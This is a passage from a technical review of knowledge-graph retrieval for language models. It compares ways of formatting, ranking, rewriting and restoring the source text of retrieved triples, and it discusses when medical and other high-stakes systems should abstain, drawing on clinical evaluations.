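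1. Reasoning: I need to know which enzyme breaks down warfarin. Summary: CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin.
2. Reasoning: I need to know which of the two antibiotics inhibits CYP2C9. Summary: Metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9.

The answering model then reads the whole output. The loop retrieves nothing new between steps, so it can organise the triples but can't add any that are missing. It also doesn't check them, so if the subgraph contained the false triple about cefalexin, the second summary would probably include it.

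### How CoTKR's rewriter learns

Training has two stages. In the first, ChatGPT writes a reference text from a question, its triples and three worked examples. Wu and colleagues keep the text only if the answering model then names every correct answer. A smaller model, Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, learns to reproduce the texts they kept.

The second stage adapts the rewriter to one particular answering model:

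1. The rewriter produces several versions of the text for the same question.
2. The version that contains the most correct answers becomes the preferred one, and the version with the fewest becomes the rejected one. If they tie, the system takes the two versions that differ most in meaning and has the answering model use each. ChatGPT then judges the two responses, with the correct answer in its prompt.
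3. ChatGPT paraphrases the preferred version. It receives the correct answer here too, along with an instruction to include all the answers in their original words.
4. The rewriter trains on the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO makes the preferred text k⁺ more likely relative to the rejected text k⁻. In its standard form, it minimises

L = −log σ(r(k⁺) − r(k⁻)), where r(k) = β log [p_new(k | x) / p_old(k | x)]

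Here x is the question with its triples, p_old and p_new are the probabilities of a text before and during this stage, β is a weight, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. (The *CoTKR* paper prints r without the logarithm and β.)

### How much of the gain comes from the loop

The table shows results on two sets of questions over Freebase. ChatGPT answered the questions and Llama 3 8B rewrote the triples. Each system started from up to 30 retrieved triples. "Any" is the Hit score, which the paper calls accuracy, and "all" is the percentage of responses that contain every correct answer.

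| Facts in the prompt | GrailQA, any | GrailQA, all | GraphQuestions, any | GraphQuestions, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.91 | 20.14 | 35.87 | 22.09 |
| Triples | 57.76 | 44.73 | 55.03 | 41.63 |
| KG-to-text | 55.76 | 43.90 | 52.40 | 39.83 |
| Summary | 57.55 | 46.80 | 54.95 | 40.75 |
| CoTKR, first stage only | 58.33 | 48.65 | 53.19 | 43.17 |
| CoTKR, both stages | 61.51 | 52.67 | 56.37 | 45.26 |

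KG-to-text is the method from *Retrieve-Rewrite-Answer*, and here it did worse than plain triples on every measure. In another test on ComplexWebQuestions, with ChatGPT rewriting and Mistral 7B answering, it scored 35.96%, slightly below the 36.82% that Mistral reached with no facts. The results probably differ from those on the film questions because a rewriter can lose or garble far more in thirty triples from a graph with many relations than in a few short paths about films.

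The full version of CoTKR beat triples by 3.75 points on GrailQA, or about 250 of 6,763 questions, and by 1.34 points on GraphQuestions, or about 32 of 2,395. Its advantage was larger for complete lists of answers, at 7.94 and 3.63 points. This may be because a summary can gather several answers into one sentence.

But the alternating loop accounts for little of CoTKR's advantage. With first-stage training alone, CoTKR beat the one-step summary by 0.78 points on GrailQA and trailed it by 1.76 on GraphQuestions. The second stage, which only CoTKR received, then added 3.18 points on each dataset. The summary baseline represents EFSUM but omits its preference training. Giving the summariser the same second stage would show whether the loop matters.

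Later results also give some reason to doubt the loop. When Canedo told six newer models to think step by step and follow connections one hop at a time, F1 fell by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions of two to four hops. Canedo gave this instruction to the answering model rather than to a separate rewriter, so the result doesn't test CoTKR directly.

### What it means to train on the correct answer

The correct answer shapes CoTKR's training text in both stages, although the rewriter doesn't get the answers to test questions. The paraphrasing prompt requires the text to include all the correct answers, even if the retrieved triples don't contain them. In those cases the training text asserts something that its triples don't support, which trains the rewriter to state answers without evidence.

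On GraphQuestions, with ChatGPT answering and Llama 3 rewriting, the paraphrases account for about half of the second stage's gain. Accuracy was 53.19% before the second stage, 54.70% after a second stage without paraphrases and 56.37% after one with them. Plain triples scored 55.03%, so in this setting CoTKR beat them only with the paraphrases.

Some of the gain could also come from the rewriter's parametric knowledge. If Llama 3 learned an answer in training that the triples lack, it can add that answer to the text and raise the score without help from the graph. Wu and colleagues could have tested this by prompting the rewriter to write background for each question without giving it the triples. Counting the statements in its output that the triples don't support would also help, since their scores measure only the final answers.

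### Seven formats on newer models

The models in these experiments are now old. Canedo tested six newer ones with the same 50-triple subgraphs in seven formats. Five of the formats scored almost the same:

- "prose", which joins the three parts of each triple and adds a full stop (F1 between 0.580 and 0.589, like the next four)
- a table with a column for each part
- Turtle and N-Triples, two standard notations for graph data
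- Cypher, a language for querying graph databases

The other two, JSON-LD and RDF/XML, scored 0.503 and 0.495. Almost all of the difference came from simple questions. The gap between the best and worst formats was 0.234 for one-hop questions and 0.036 for three-hop questions. The gap narrowed partly because the models' average score fell from 0.823 at one hop to 0.311 at three, but it also shrank as a share of the score.

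Canedo's likely explanation is that JSON-LD and RDF/XML identify relations only by Wikidata's codes. A model that reads "P166" has to know that the code means "award received". The one-hop gap was only 0.021 among the five formats Canedo lists as having readable names. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because N-Triples did well with an average of 2,383 tokens per subgraph, compared with 644 for prose.

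Turtle had the highest F1 of all the formats, even though the paper's sample of it shows relation codes without names, just like its sample of RDF/XML. Either the Turtle sample omits names that the models saw, or missing names don't fully explain the differences in F1. Canedo acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of names from that of syntax. Doing so would require testing JSON-LD with names and prose without them. Readable names are still worth including because they are easy to look up.

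Formats with similar answer F1 can differ in how accurately the model cites its evidence. With prose, 90.2% of cited triples matched the supplied facts, compared with 79.6% with Turtle. A system that shows its evidence to users should therefore avoid Turtle.

These results apply to syntax rather than fluent rewriting, because Canedo's "prose" contains strings such as "Sungkyunkwan University country South Korea", which are linearised triples without the brackets.

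Two other recent works compare triples with full sentences. *OMNIA* (2026) presents a system for completing graphs that asks a language model whether candidate facts are true. The paper singles out WN18RR, a dataset based on the dictionary WordNet, as a case where triples gave better results than sentences, and attributes this to the dataset's odd labels, which end in strings like ".nn.02". In one example, the model changed its verdict to "true" when it read the claim as "A member of the Theophrastaceae is a pistachio tree", which is false because pistachios belong to the cashew family. Fluent wording can apparently make a model more likely to accept a doubtful fact.

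*Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) presents KnowGPT, which chooses for each question whether to use triples, sentences or a description of the graph. The paper recommends triples for simple one-hop questions and describes a commonsense question that GPT-3.5 answered correctly only when given sentences. A single example is weak evidence, especially from such an old model, but it is plausible that the best form depends on the question.

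### Does the order of triples matter?

Reordering triples takes less work than rewriting them. Dai and colleagues trained a scorer that could tell with 98.89% accuracy whether a triple was on the answer path, at least on its own test data. They used its scores to group triples under relevance headings, sort them from most to least relevant, or print the score after each triple. The table gives exact-match accuracy.

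| Model and question set | Shuffled | Grouped | Ranked | With scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 50.60 | 48.71 | 50.01 | 52.48 |
| ChatGPT, KQAPro | 54.03 | 50.25 | 52.29 | 54.03 |
| Vicuna 7B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 32.84 | 33.49 | 35.72 | 26.14 |
| Vicuna 7B, KQAPro | 27.63 | 27.74 | 31.32 | 24.92 |
| Vicuna 13B, LC-QuAD 2.0 | 42.98 | 45.10 | 45.13 | 42.57 |
| Vicuna 13B, KQAPro | 32.75 | 36.05 | 37.64 | 35.12 |

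Ranking raised the Vicuna models' accuracy by 2.2 to 4.9 points and slightly lowered ChatGPT's. The prompt also described the triples as ordered by relevance, so the wording may have contributed. This makes it more plausible that GraphRAG-Filtering helped its small Llama 2 model partly by putting the best paths first, not only by removing others.

For newer models, the order of triples doesn't seem to matter. Canedo compared prompts that kept the answer path together at the start with prompts that scattered it at random. F1 differed by 0.006, and with 200 triples it differed by 0.005 in the other direction. Those prompts were short, so order could still matter in much longer ones.

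### Putting the source text back

When a program builds a graph from documents, each triple loses the sentence around it. Huang, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Information Loss in Knowledge Graphs for GraphRAG*, restore that sentence with a system called TCR-QF. Its context step works like this:

1. While building the graph, record which documents each entity came from.
2. For each retrieved triple, collect all the sentences in the documents linked to its subject or its object.
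3. Join the triple's three parts into a string, such as "metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9", and compare its embedding with that of every sentence.
4. Attach the most similar sentence to the triple.

In a separate feedback step, the model identifies what information is still missing, and the system searches the documents for it and adds new triples to the graph. This repeats for up to 20 rounds. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, for GPT-4o mini on 1,200 questions per set. The baseline is ToG's step-by-step exploration of the graph.

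| System | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| ToG | 40.0% | 42.0% |
| With source sentences | 48.1% | 49.4% |
| With feedback | 56.8% | 51.5% |
| With both | 59.8% | 55.8% |

Source sentences added 8.1 and 7.4 points by themselves, and 3.0 and 4.3 points on top of the feedback step. (The paper's headline gain of 29.1% is a relative figure for the whole system. Across five question sets, it averages 8.6 points over GraphRAG, the strongest baseline.)

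The sentences may have helped by restoring lost context, but they may also have supplied facts that the extraction step missed, including the answer itself. Simply having text doesn't explain the gain, since ordinary text retrieval scored only 33.9% and 41.1%. Huang and colleagues didn't test the same sentences without the triples, so it's unclear whether the triples still contribute once they have led the system to the right sentence.

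The method for finding the sentence also has a weakness, because the sentence most similar to a bare triple is likely to state the fact without its conditions. If one sentence in a paper says "metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9" and another says that the effect appeared in laboratory cells, the system will probably attach the first and lose the condition again. This is easy to fix, because the model is already prompted to give an exact quotation supporting each relation when it extracts the triples. The system could store that quotation and the sentences on either side of it instead of searching for a sentence.

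Restoration works only if the source text is available. A system may have no passage to attach to a triple from a curated graph such as UMLS.

### What rewriting can get wrong

Rewriting can drop the conditions under which a fact holds. The invented source sentence about metronidazole mentions laboratory cells, but a summariser could easily shorten it to "metronidazole inhibits CYP2C9". It could just as easily drop doses, patient groups or the word "may", and a doctor who reads only the summary can't tell that anything is missing.

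Rewriting can also invent a link. A fluent sentence needs a verb, and for the UMLS triple about myopia and hyperglycaemia, "causes" reads better than "is clinically associated with". Rewriting can also lose a link that the triples contain. In one example from *CoTKR*, the question asked for the unit of area in the measurement system that measures electric field strength in volts per metre. The retrieved triples gave both units for the International System of Units, but the one-step summary stated that the system had no direct relation to a specific unit of area, and the answering model repeated the mistake.

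The most serious risk is that the rewriter puts a wrong answer into the text. For example, the false triple or the rewriter's own faulty memory could lead it to write that cefalexin is the more dangerous antibiotic. The answering model would then receive this conclusion as one of the facts it is supposed to rely on, and an instruction to stay grounded in those facts would make the problem worse.

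A system can limit these risks by keeping the original triples in the prompt beside the summary and numbering them, so that each sentence of the summary can cite its source triple. A program can also flag any drug or disease that appears in the summary but in none of the triples. This check would catch an entity that the rewriter added, but not a false relation between two entities in the triples.

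### Which operation to use

The evidence favours restoring context if the graph was built from documents that the system still has. Of all the operations tested on realistic retrieval, this one had the largest gains over plain triples. When it finds the right passage, it also keeps the original wording, including any conditions. The evidence comes mainly from one study with one model, so a team should confirm the benefit on its own questions.

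Entities and relations need readable names, but syntax otherwise needs little attention. Turning each triple into a sentence with a general-purpose converter worked no better than using the triples themselves in most tests and sometimes worked much worse, so there is no good reason to do it.

Summaries from a rewriter trained to summarise triples beat the triples themselves by one to five points in most tests with models from 2023 and 2024, but the rewriter needs training data with known answers and an extra model call for every question. It is unknown whether summaries help current models. These models handle shuffled triples and unrelated facts well in short prompts, so they have less to gain from a summary, which can still drop a condition or invent a link.

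## Insufficient evidence in medical and other high-stakes questions

Ranking, checking and rewriting can't supply a fact that the retrieved material lacks. When evidence is missing, a system can search another source, let the model answer from its parametric knowledge, or abstain. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do.

### When a system should abstain

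Suppose that a right answer is worth b, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. That is more than zero only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good (b = 1 and c = 9), the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

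Accuracy on a multiple-choice test doesn't measure this. A wrong answer scores the same as a blank, so the penalty c is 0 and guessing can only raise the score. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions and gets 85 right, while another answers 60 and gets 57 right. The first has the higher accuracy, 85% against 57%. But if a right answer earns b = 1 point and a wrong answer loses c = 9, the first scores 85 − 135 = −50 and the second scores 57 − 27 = 30.

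Abstaining can also cause harm. If that harm is a, the threshold for answering falls to (c − a) / (b + c). For someone with chest pain, a bare refusal could do almost as much harm as a wrong answer, so the system should direct that person to emergency care.

The threshold is useful only if the system can estimate p. Researchers test this by comparing coverage, the share of questions the system answers, with risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system's confidence scores are informative, risk should fall as it declines to answer the questions with the lowest scores.

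*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) presents a method that breaks a scientific question or claim into minimal conditions, checks each against the evidence and abstains if the support is too weak. The method lowered risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, at moderate coverage even when accuracy barely improved. Without the step that breaks questions into conditions, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 55% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and a risk of 47.2% at 80% coverage. If the accuracy figure covers all the questions, declining a fifth of them slightly raised the share of wrong answers, from 45% to 47.2%, and the confidence scores would be useless for deciding when to abstain.

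### Why relevance can't reveal a gap

Suppose the warfarin graph loses the triple (metronidazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) and its Japanese duplicate. A ranker that scores each triple separately will give the remaining facts the same scores as before, so no relevance cutoff can detect the gap. To detect it, a system has to judge the facts as a set.

Pham and colleagues tested this on GRACE, their benchmark that pairs each question with five versions of one graph. Their method works like this:

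1. Connect the facts. Triples that share an entity become neighbours.
2. Compare them with the question. A small neural network passes information between neighbouring facts, across the whole graph, and between the facts and the question.
3. Mark relevance. The network estimates how likely each fact is to be critical to the answer. The prompt contains the whole graph with these scores added.
4. Estimate support. A separate part of the network combines all the facts and estimates the probability that the graph as a whole supports an answer.
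5. Answer or abstain. If that probability is below a threshold τ, the system returns "Insufficient information to answer". Otherwise, Qwen3.5-35B answers.

A system called QCFSE performs the first three steps and always passes the question to the model. QCFSE-SA adds the last two, which form a sufficiency gate.

The network learned from intact and broken graphs for 4,250 questions. To train the support estimate, Pham and colleagues used the loss

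log(1 + exp(m − γ_intact + γ_broken))

where γ is the network's raw support score and m is the margin by which the intact graph should win. A similar term compares the right question with a mismatched one, so that the network doesn't learn to approve any graph that looks complete.

The table gives accuracy on three versions of the graph. On broken graphs, the correct response is to abstain.

| Graph | No marking | Relevance marking | Marking and gate |
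|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62.76% | 69.02% | 69.02% |
| Broken | 55.41% | 47.39% | 67.85% |
| With plausible distractors | 62.14% | 66.63% | 60.10% |

Marking relevant facts made the model better at answering questions but worse at recognizing when it should not answer. When part of the answer path is missing from the graph, the marks probably draw the model's attention to the remaining facts and encourage it to guess the rest.

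The gate more than reversed that loss, but it also rejected many graphs that contained the answer. With the gate, accuracy on distractor graphs was 60.10%, which Pham and colleagues report as a fall of 2.04 points from the unmarked system. Compared with marking alone, which isolates the gate's effect, accuracy fell by 6.53 points, so the gate blocked about 263 correct answers across 4,028 questions. It blocked none on intact graphs.

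As Pham and colleagues acknowledge, the method may exploit the "Unknown entity" label mentioned earlier, so its gain on broken graphs may not carry over to real ones. The system doesn't seem to rely on the label alone, because it still answered about a third of the broken graphs, while a gate that only looked for the label could have caught nearly all of them. Repeating the test without the label would show how much it contributes.

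The threshold also isn't suitable for medicine. Pham and colleagues chose τ to maximise average accuracy over the five versions, a measure that counts a wrong answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. If a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, τ should be higher, and the gate would reject even more answerable questions.

A sufficiency gate doesn't check whether the retrieved facts are true, either. Even a perfect one would let the model answer from the false triple about cefalexin, because that triple completes a path to the wrong drug.

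### Gates that see only the question

Deciding before retrieving anything takes less computation. Pham and colleagues trained two small models to predict from the question alone whether the answering model could answer without the graph. When the prediction was yes, the system skipped retrieval.

Always retrieving gave an average accuracy of 55.41% over the five versions. The more cautious gate skipped retrieval for 11.59% of questions and raised accuracy by 1.40 points. The more aggressive one skipped it for 68.42% and lowered accuracy by 2.32 points. Most of that loss came from graphs in which a false answer had replaced the true one, where accuracy fell by 9.66 points. GRACE counts the false answer as correct, so some of those losses would be improvements in practice. But a gate that skips retrieval because the model seems able to answer without it would also skip a new safety warning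 that contradicts what the model learned in training.

Such a gate can't detect missing evidence, because it gives the same result whether the graph is intact or broken. It is better suited to recognising questions outside a system's subject.

When a system abstains, the reason matters to the user. *PassiveQA* (2026) describes an agent that distinguishes between topics missing from its knowledge base and topics that are present but lack the required information. For the warfarin question, a pharmacist would know what to look up after reading "the graph has no information on metronidazole's effect on CYP2C9", but not after reading "I can't answer that".

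### Returning to the source text

If a system built its graph from documents, a fact missing from the graph's triples may still be in the text, so the system doesn't have to refuse to answer. *Don't Worry About Quality* presents CS-RAG, a March 2026 system that decides at each hop whether to use the graph or go back to the documents.

CS-RAG first splits a question into an ordered list of facts to find, such as "Apollo 13, nominated for, ?award". For each one it collects matching triples from the graph, scores them with a cross-encoder and turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. It then computes the effective number of candidates:

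N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

When one candidate clearly leads, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, N is about 1.2. With 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, N is about 2.9. If N is no higher than a threshold γ (1.5 to 2.0 in the main experiments), the system uses the candidates as starting points for the next hop. Otherwise it searches the source passages for that fact and doesn't follow the graph any further from there.

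This check measures whether the scores favour one candidate, not whether the evidence is sufficient. If the graph wrongly connects cefalexin, and no other antibiotic, to CYP2C9, the scores will probably concentrate on that false triple and the check will pass. If four countries border Greece and all four triples score equally, N is 4 and the check fails, although the evidence is complete. A wrong fail only causes an unnecessary text search, but a wrong pass can lead to a wrong answer. In the paper's audit, 5% to 18% of the hops that passed had no candidate that the reference evidence supported.

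To test robustness, the researchers corrupted 10% to 50% of the eligible triples by making them false, making them vague, or removing information. CS-RAG's F1 stayed almost flat on all three question sets, while the scores of four other graph systems fell. But the source passages remained intact, and CS-RAG's final prompt contains passages instead of triples. Much of its stability may therefore come from reading undamaged text, and the paper doesn't rule this out by comparing CS-RAG with plain text retrieval over the same passages. The text search also covered only the passages that come with each question in the dataset, which is far easier than searching a hospital's whole library.

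Changing γ gives some support for this explanation. On HotpotQA, F1 was 72.1 at the strictest setting, where only 20.4% of hops relied on the graph, and 62.4 at the loosest, where 83.4% did. MuSiQue shows the same trend, and 2Wiki was the only dataset where a moderate setting worked best. Relying on the graph mainly saved time and tokens.

Removing the check lowered F1 on HotpotQA from 69.8 to 64.7, but that version also had no text recovery, so the drop can't be attributed to the check alone. CS-RAG never abstains, so the model has to answer even if the passages also lack the fact.

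### A fallback that can end in abstention

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A2RAG*, combine a return to the text with the option to decline:

1. Compare the question with summaries of the documents. If none is close enough, abstain.
2. Collect the one-hop triples around the question's entities.
3. If these seem insufficient, look for nodes that connect at least two of the entities within a few hops.
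4. If the evidence still seems insufficient, run a version of PageRank that starts from the question's entities, and retrieve the passages behind the highest-scoring nodes.
5. Draft an answer. Check that the evidence is relevant, that it supports the answer and that the answer resolves the question.
6. If a check fails, rewrite the question to address that failure and try again. After a fixed number of attempts, typically two or three, abstain.

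On HotpotQA, the system answered 58% of questions at the one-hop stage, 25% at the connecting nodes and 13% at the fallback, and did not answer the other 4%. Only 32.2% of its answers exactly matched the reference, and F1 was 43.7. Exact matching rejects some correct answers with different wording, but the gap between 96% answered and 32.2% matched is so large that the checks must have let through many wrong answers. A refusal rate of 4% is far too low for a system with that accuracy when errors can do serious harm.

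The researchers also deleted parts of the graph and left the documents unchanged. The table shows the percentage of required passages that appeared among the top five on HotpotQA.

| System | Intact graph | 40% of nodes deleted |
|---|---|---|
| LightRAG | 67.5 | 44.5 |
| A2RAG | 73.6 | 59.7 |
| Text retrieval only | 59.0 | 58.0 |

A2RAG handled missing nodes much better than LightRAG did, but when 40% of the nodes were missing, it had almost no advantage over searching the text directly. The test measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether A2RAG abstained more often as evidence disappeared.

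*Beyond Explicit Edges* (Gao and Metaxas, 2026) routes questions in the opposite direction, trying ordinary text retrieval first for simple questions and moving them to the graph if the answer has low confidence. The graph search, INSES, uses a language model to check after each step whether the evidence is sufficient. It also jumps between nodes with similar embeddings, such as "butterfly" and "adult butterflies", to get around missing links. This could repair a path that runs through two names for CYP2C9. But two antibiotics may also have similar embeddings, and the system relies on the language model to reject such false links. If the search reaches its limit of six rounds without enough evidence, it returns whatever it has found.

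### Finance and law

There is much less evidence on this problem from graph-based systems in finance and law than in medicine. Liu and colleagues ran A2RAG on the operation manuals of a financial trading platform. With 20% of the graph removed, it retrieved 67.7% of the required passages in its top five, compared with 46.5% for LightRAG. They don't report how many answers were wrong or how often the system abstained.

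The A2RAG paper's most useful contribution for finance is an invented compliance example. A document states that Bank A may make high-leverage trades in Region X, provided that daily volatility stays below 2.0%. Extraction reduces this to (Bank A, permitted in, Region X). The triple seems to answer whether the trade is allowed, so a sufficiency check could approve it at the one-hop stage, where A2RAG's evidence consists of triples. The model would then never receive the passage with the volatility limit. A system for compliance questions should therefore fetch the source passage even when the graph seems complete.

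The closest evidence for law is DEG-RAG's test on legal documents, which didn't measure whether answers were true. Neither that test nor the one on trading manuals shows how often a system would give harmful legal or financial advice.

### What clinicians found in retrieved evidence

The most detailed clinical evidence comes from text retrieval. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts make 80,482 judgements about 200 questions, the passages retrieved for those questions, and 800 answers. Half the questions came from patients and half resembled US medical licensing questions. For each question, the experts worked from a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain.

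Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages contained any of the required facts, and for 31% of questions none did. Retrieval lowered the share of fully factual answers from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o (12 fewer answers out of 200) and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Missing evidence also made the models leave out required facts. When retrieval failed to find support for such facts, Llama included 39.4% of them, down from 46.7% without retrieval, and GPT-4o included 56.4%, down from 58.1%. When the system retrieved the evidence and the model cited it, both models included more of the required facts than they had without retrieval.

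Abstaining whenever evidence is insufficient would block many correct statements. In these figures, GPT-4o included more than half of the required facts for which retrieval had found no support. The threshold at the start of this section applies to the chance that an answer is right, which depends on the model's parametric knowledge as well as the evidence. A hospital might still require evidence so that its staff can check the answer, or it could allow unsupported answers if they are clearly labeled.

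Kim and colleagues then improved the retrieval by having a model write out its reasoning first to guide the search, and by removing irrelevant passages with a filter trained on the experts' judgements. On published diagnostic cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, ordinary retrieval had lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 5.0 points, while the improved version lowered it by 1.0. But the changes didn't reliably supply missing evidence. In a sample of 27 cases, the improved search found no relevant passage for six, compared with five before. In one case about a child, the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus, so the search never found evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

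Better average accuracy didn't prevent the most serious omissions either. In a blinded review of 40 dermatology cases, answers from Llama models missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six cases, whether the models used no retrieval, ordinary retrieval or improved retrieval.

### A clinical comparison of graphs and text

Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026) tested a graph directly in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*. Their team at the Mayo Clinic wrote 250 questions about recovery from surgery and compared three systems that used the same documents and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three clinicians rated the answers without knowing which system produced them.

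| System | Clinical questions (220) | Emergencies among them (20) | Out-of-scope questions (30) | All (250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 50.9% | 65.0% | 93.3% | 56.0% |
| Text only | 96.4% | 75.0% | 83.3% | 94.8% |
| Graph and text | 97.3% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 96.8% |

The graph-only system failed on 108 clinical questions but abstained on only two questions in the whole set (0.8%). Its prompt included an instruction to use only retrieved evidence, but this alone wasn't enough for the system to detect when evidence was missing. A step that prompted the model to try again after abstaining may have made this problem worse. The graph was also simple, with five kinds of relation extracted by rules, and a richer graph would probably do better.

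The hybrid answered five more questions correctly than text retrieval, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.062 before correction for multiple comparisons). Three of the five were out-of-scope questions, where the right response was to decline. For 112 questions (44.8%), the hybrid's final answer was a copy of the text system's. The paper describes this as a fallback for when the hybrid abstained. If so, the hybrid first declined all 112 questions, and most of those refusals were probably unnecessary because the text system answered so accurately.

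Both systems with text exceed a 90% threshold on clinical questions overall, but not on emergencies. They missed a possible blood clot and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm, both of which need urgent care. There were only 20 emergencies, but the 95% confidence interval, 53% to 89%, is entirely below the threshold.

The study is a weak test of how systems handle missing evidence, because the team took the reference answers for its routine questions from the same documents that the systems searched. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* has a similar limitation. Three blinded experts compared answers to 80 questions with and without a graph, but the researchers wrote the questions from evidence already in that graph, whereas a test of abstention needs questions that the graph can't answer.

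### What a clinical deployment would have to measure

A hospital should count harmful errors separately from other mistakes. Clinicians should rate how much harm each wrong or incomplete answer could cause, including true answers that leave out a contraindication or an urgent diagnosis. This takes a large sample, because even if they find no harmful errors in 300 answers, the true rate could still be about 1%.

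An evaluation of abstention should measure how often the system answers when the evidence is insufficient and how often it declines when the evidence is sufficient. With only one of these measures, a system could score well by always declining or always answering. GRACE's method of deleting a necessary fact and asking the same question again would work well here, provided that no label reveals the deletion. The evaluation should report emergencies separately, because the safe response in those cases is to send the patient for help.

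The third measure is whether the cited facts support the answer. A program can confirm that a cited triple is in the graph, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it supports the claim. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a real study that had used that dose but hadn't examined its safety. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages the models cited were relevant.

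Kim and colleagues also recommend comparing the system with the same model without retrieval, and repeating the comparison whenever the model, retriever, documents or intended use changes.

*Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval-augmented language models in health care. Only 28.7% formally evaluated safety, and 73.9% didn't check whether the evidence supported the answers. 10.8% tested a system prospectively, in a clinical workflow or in actual use. Six of the 27 studies that used graphs evaluated how well the graph had been built.
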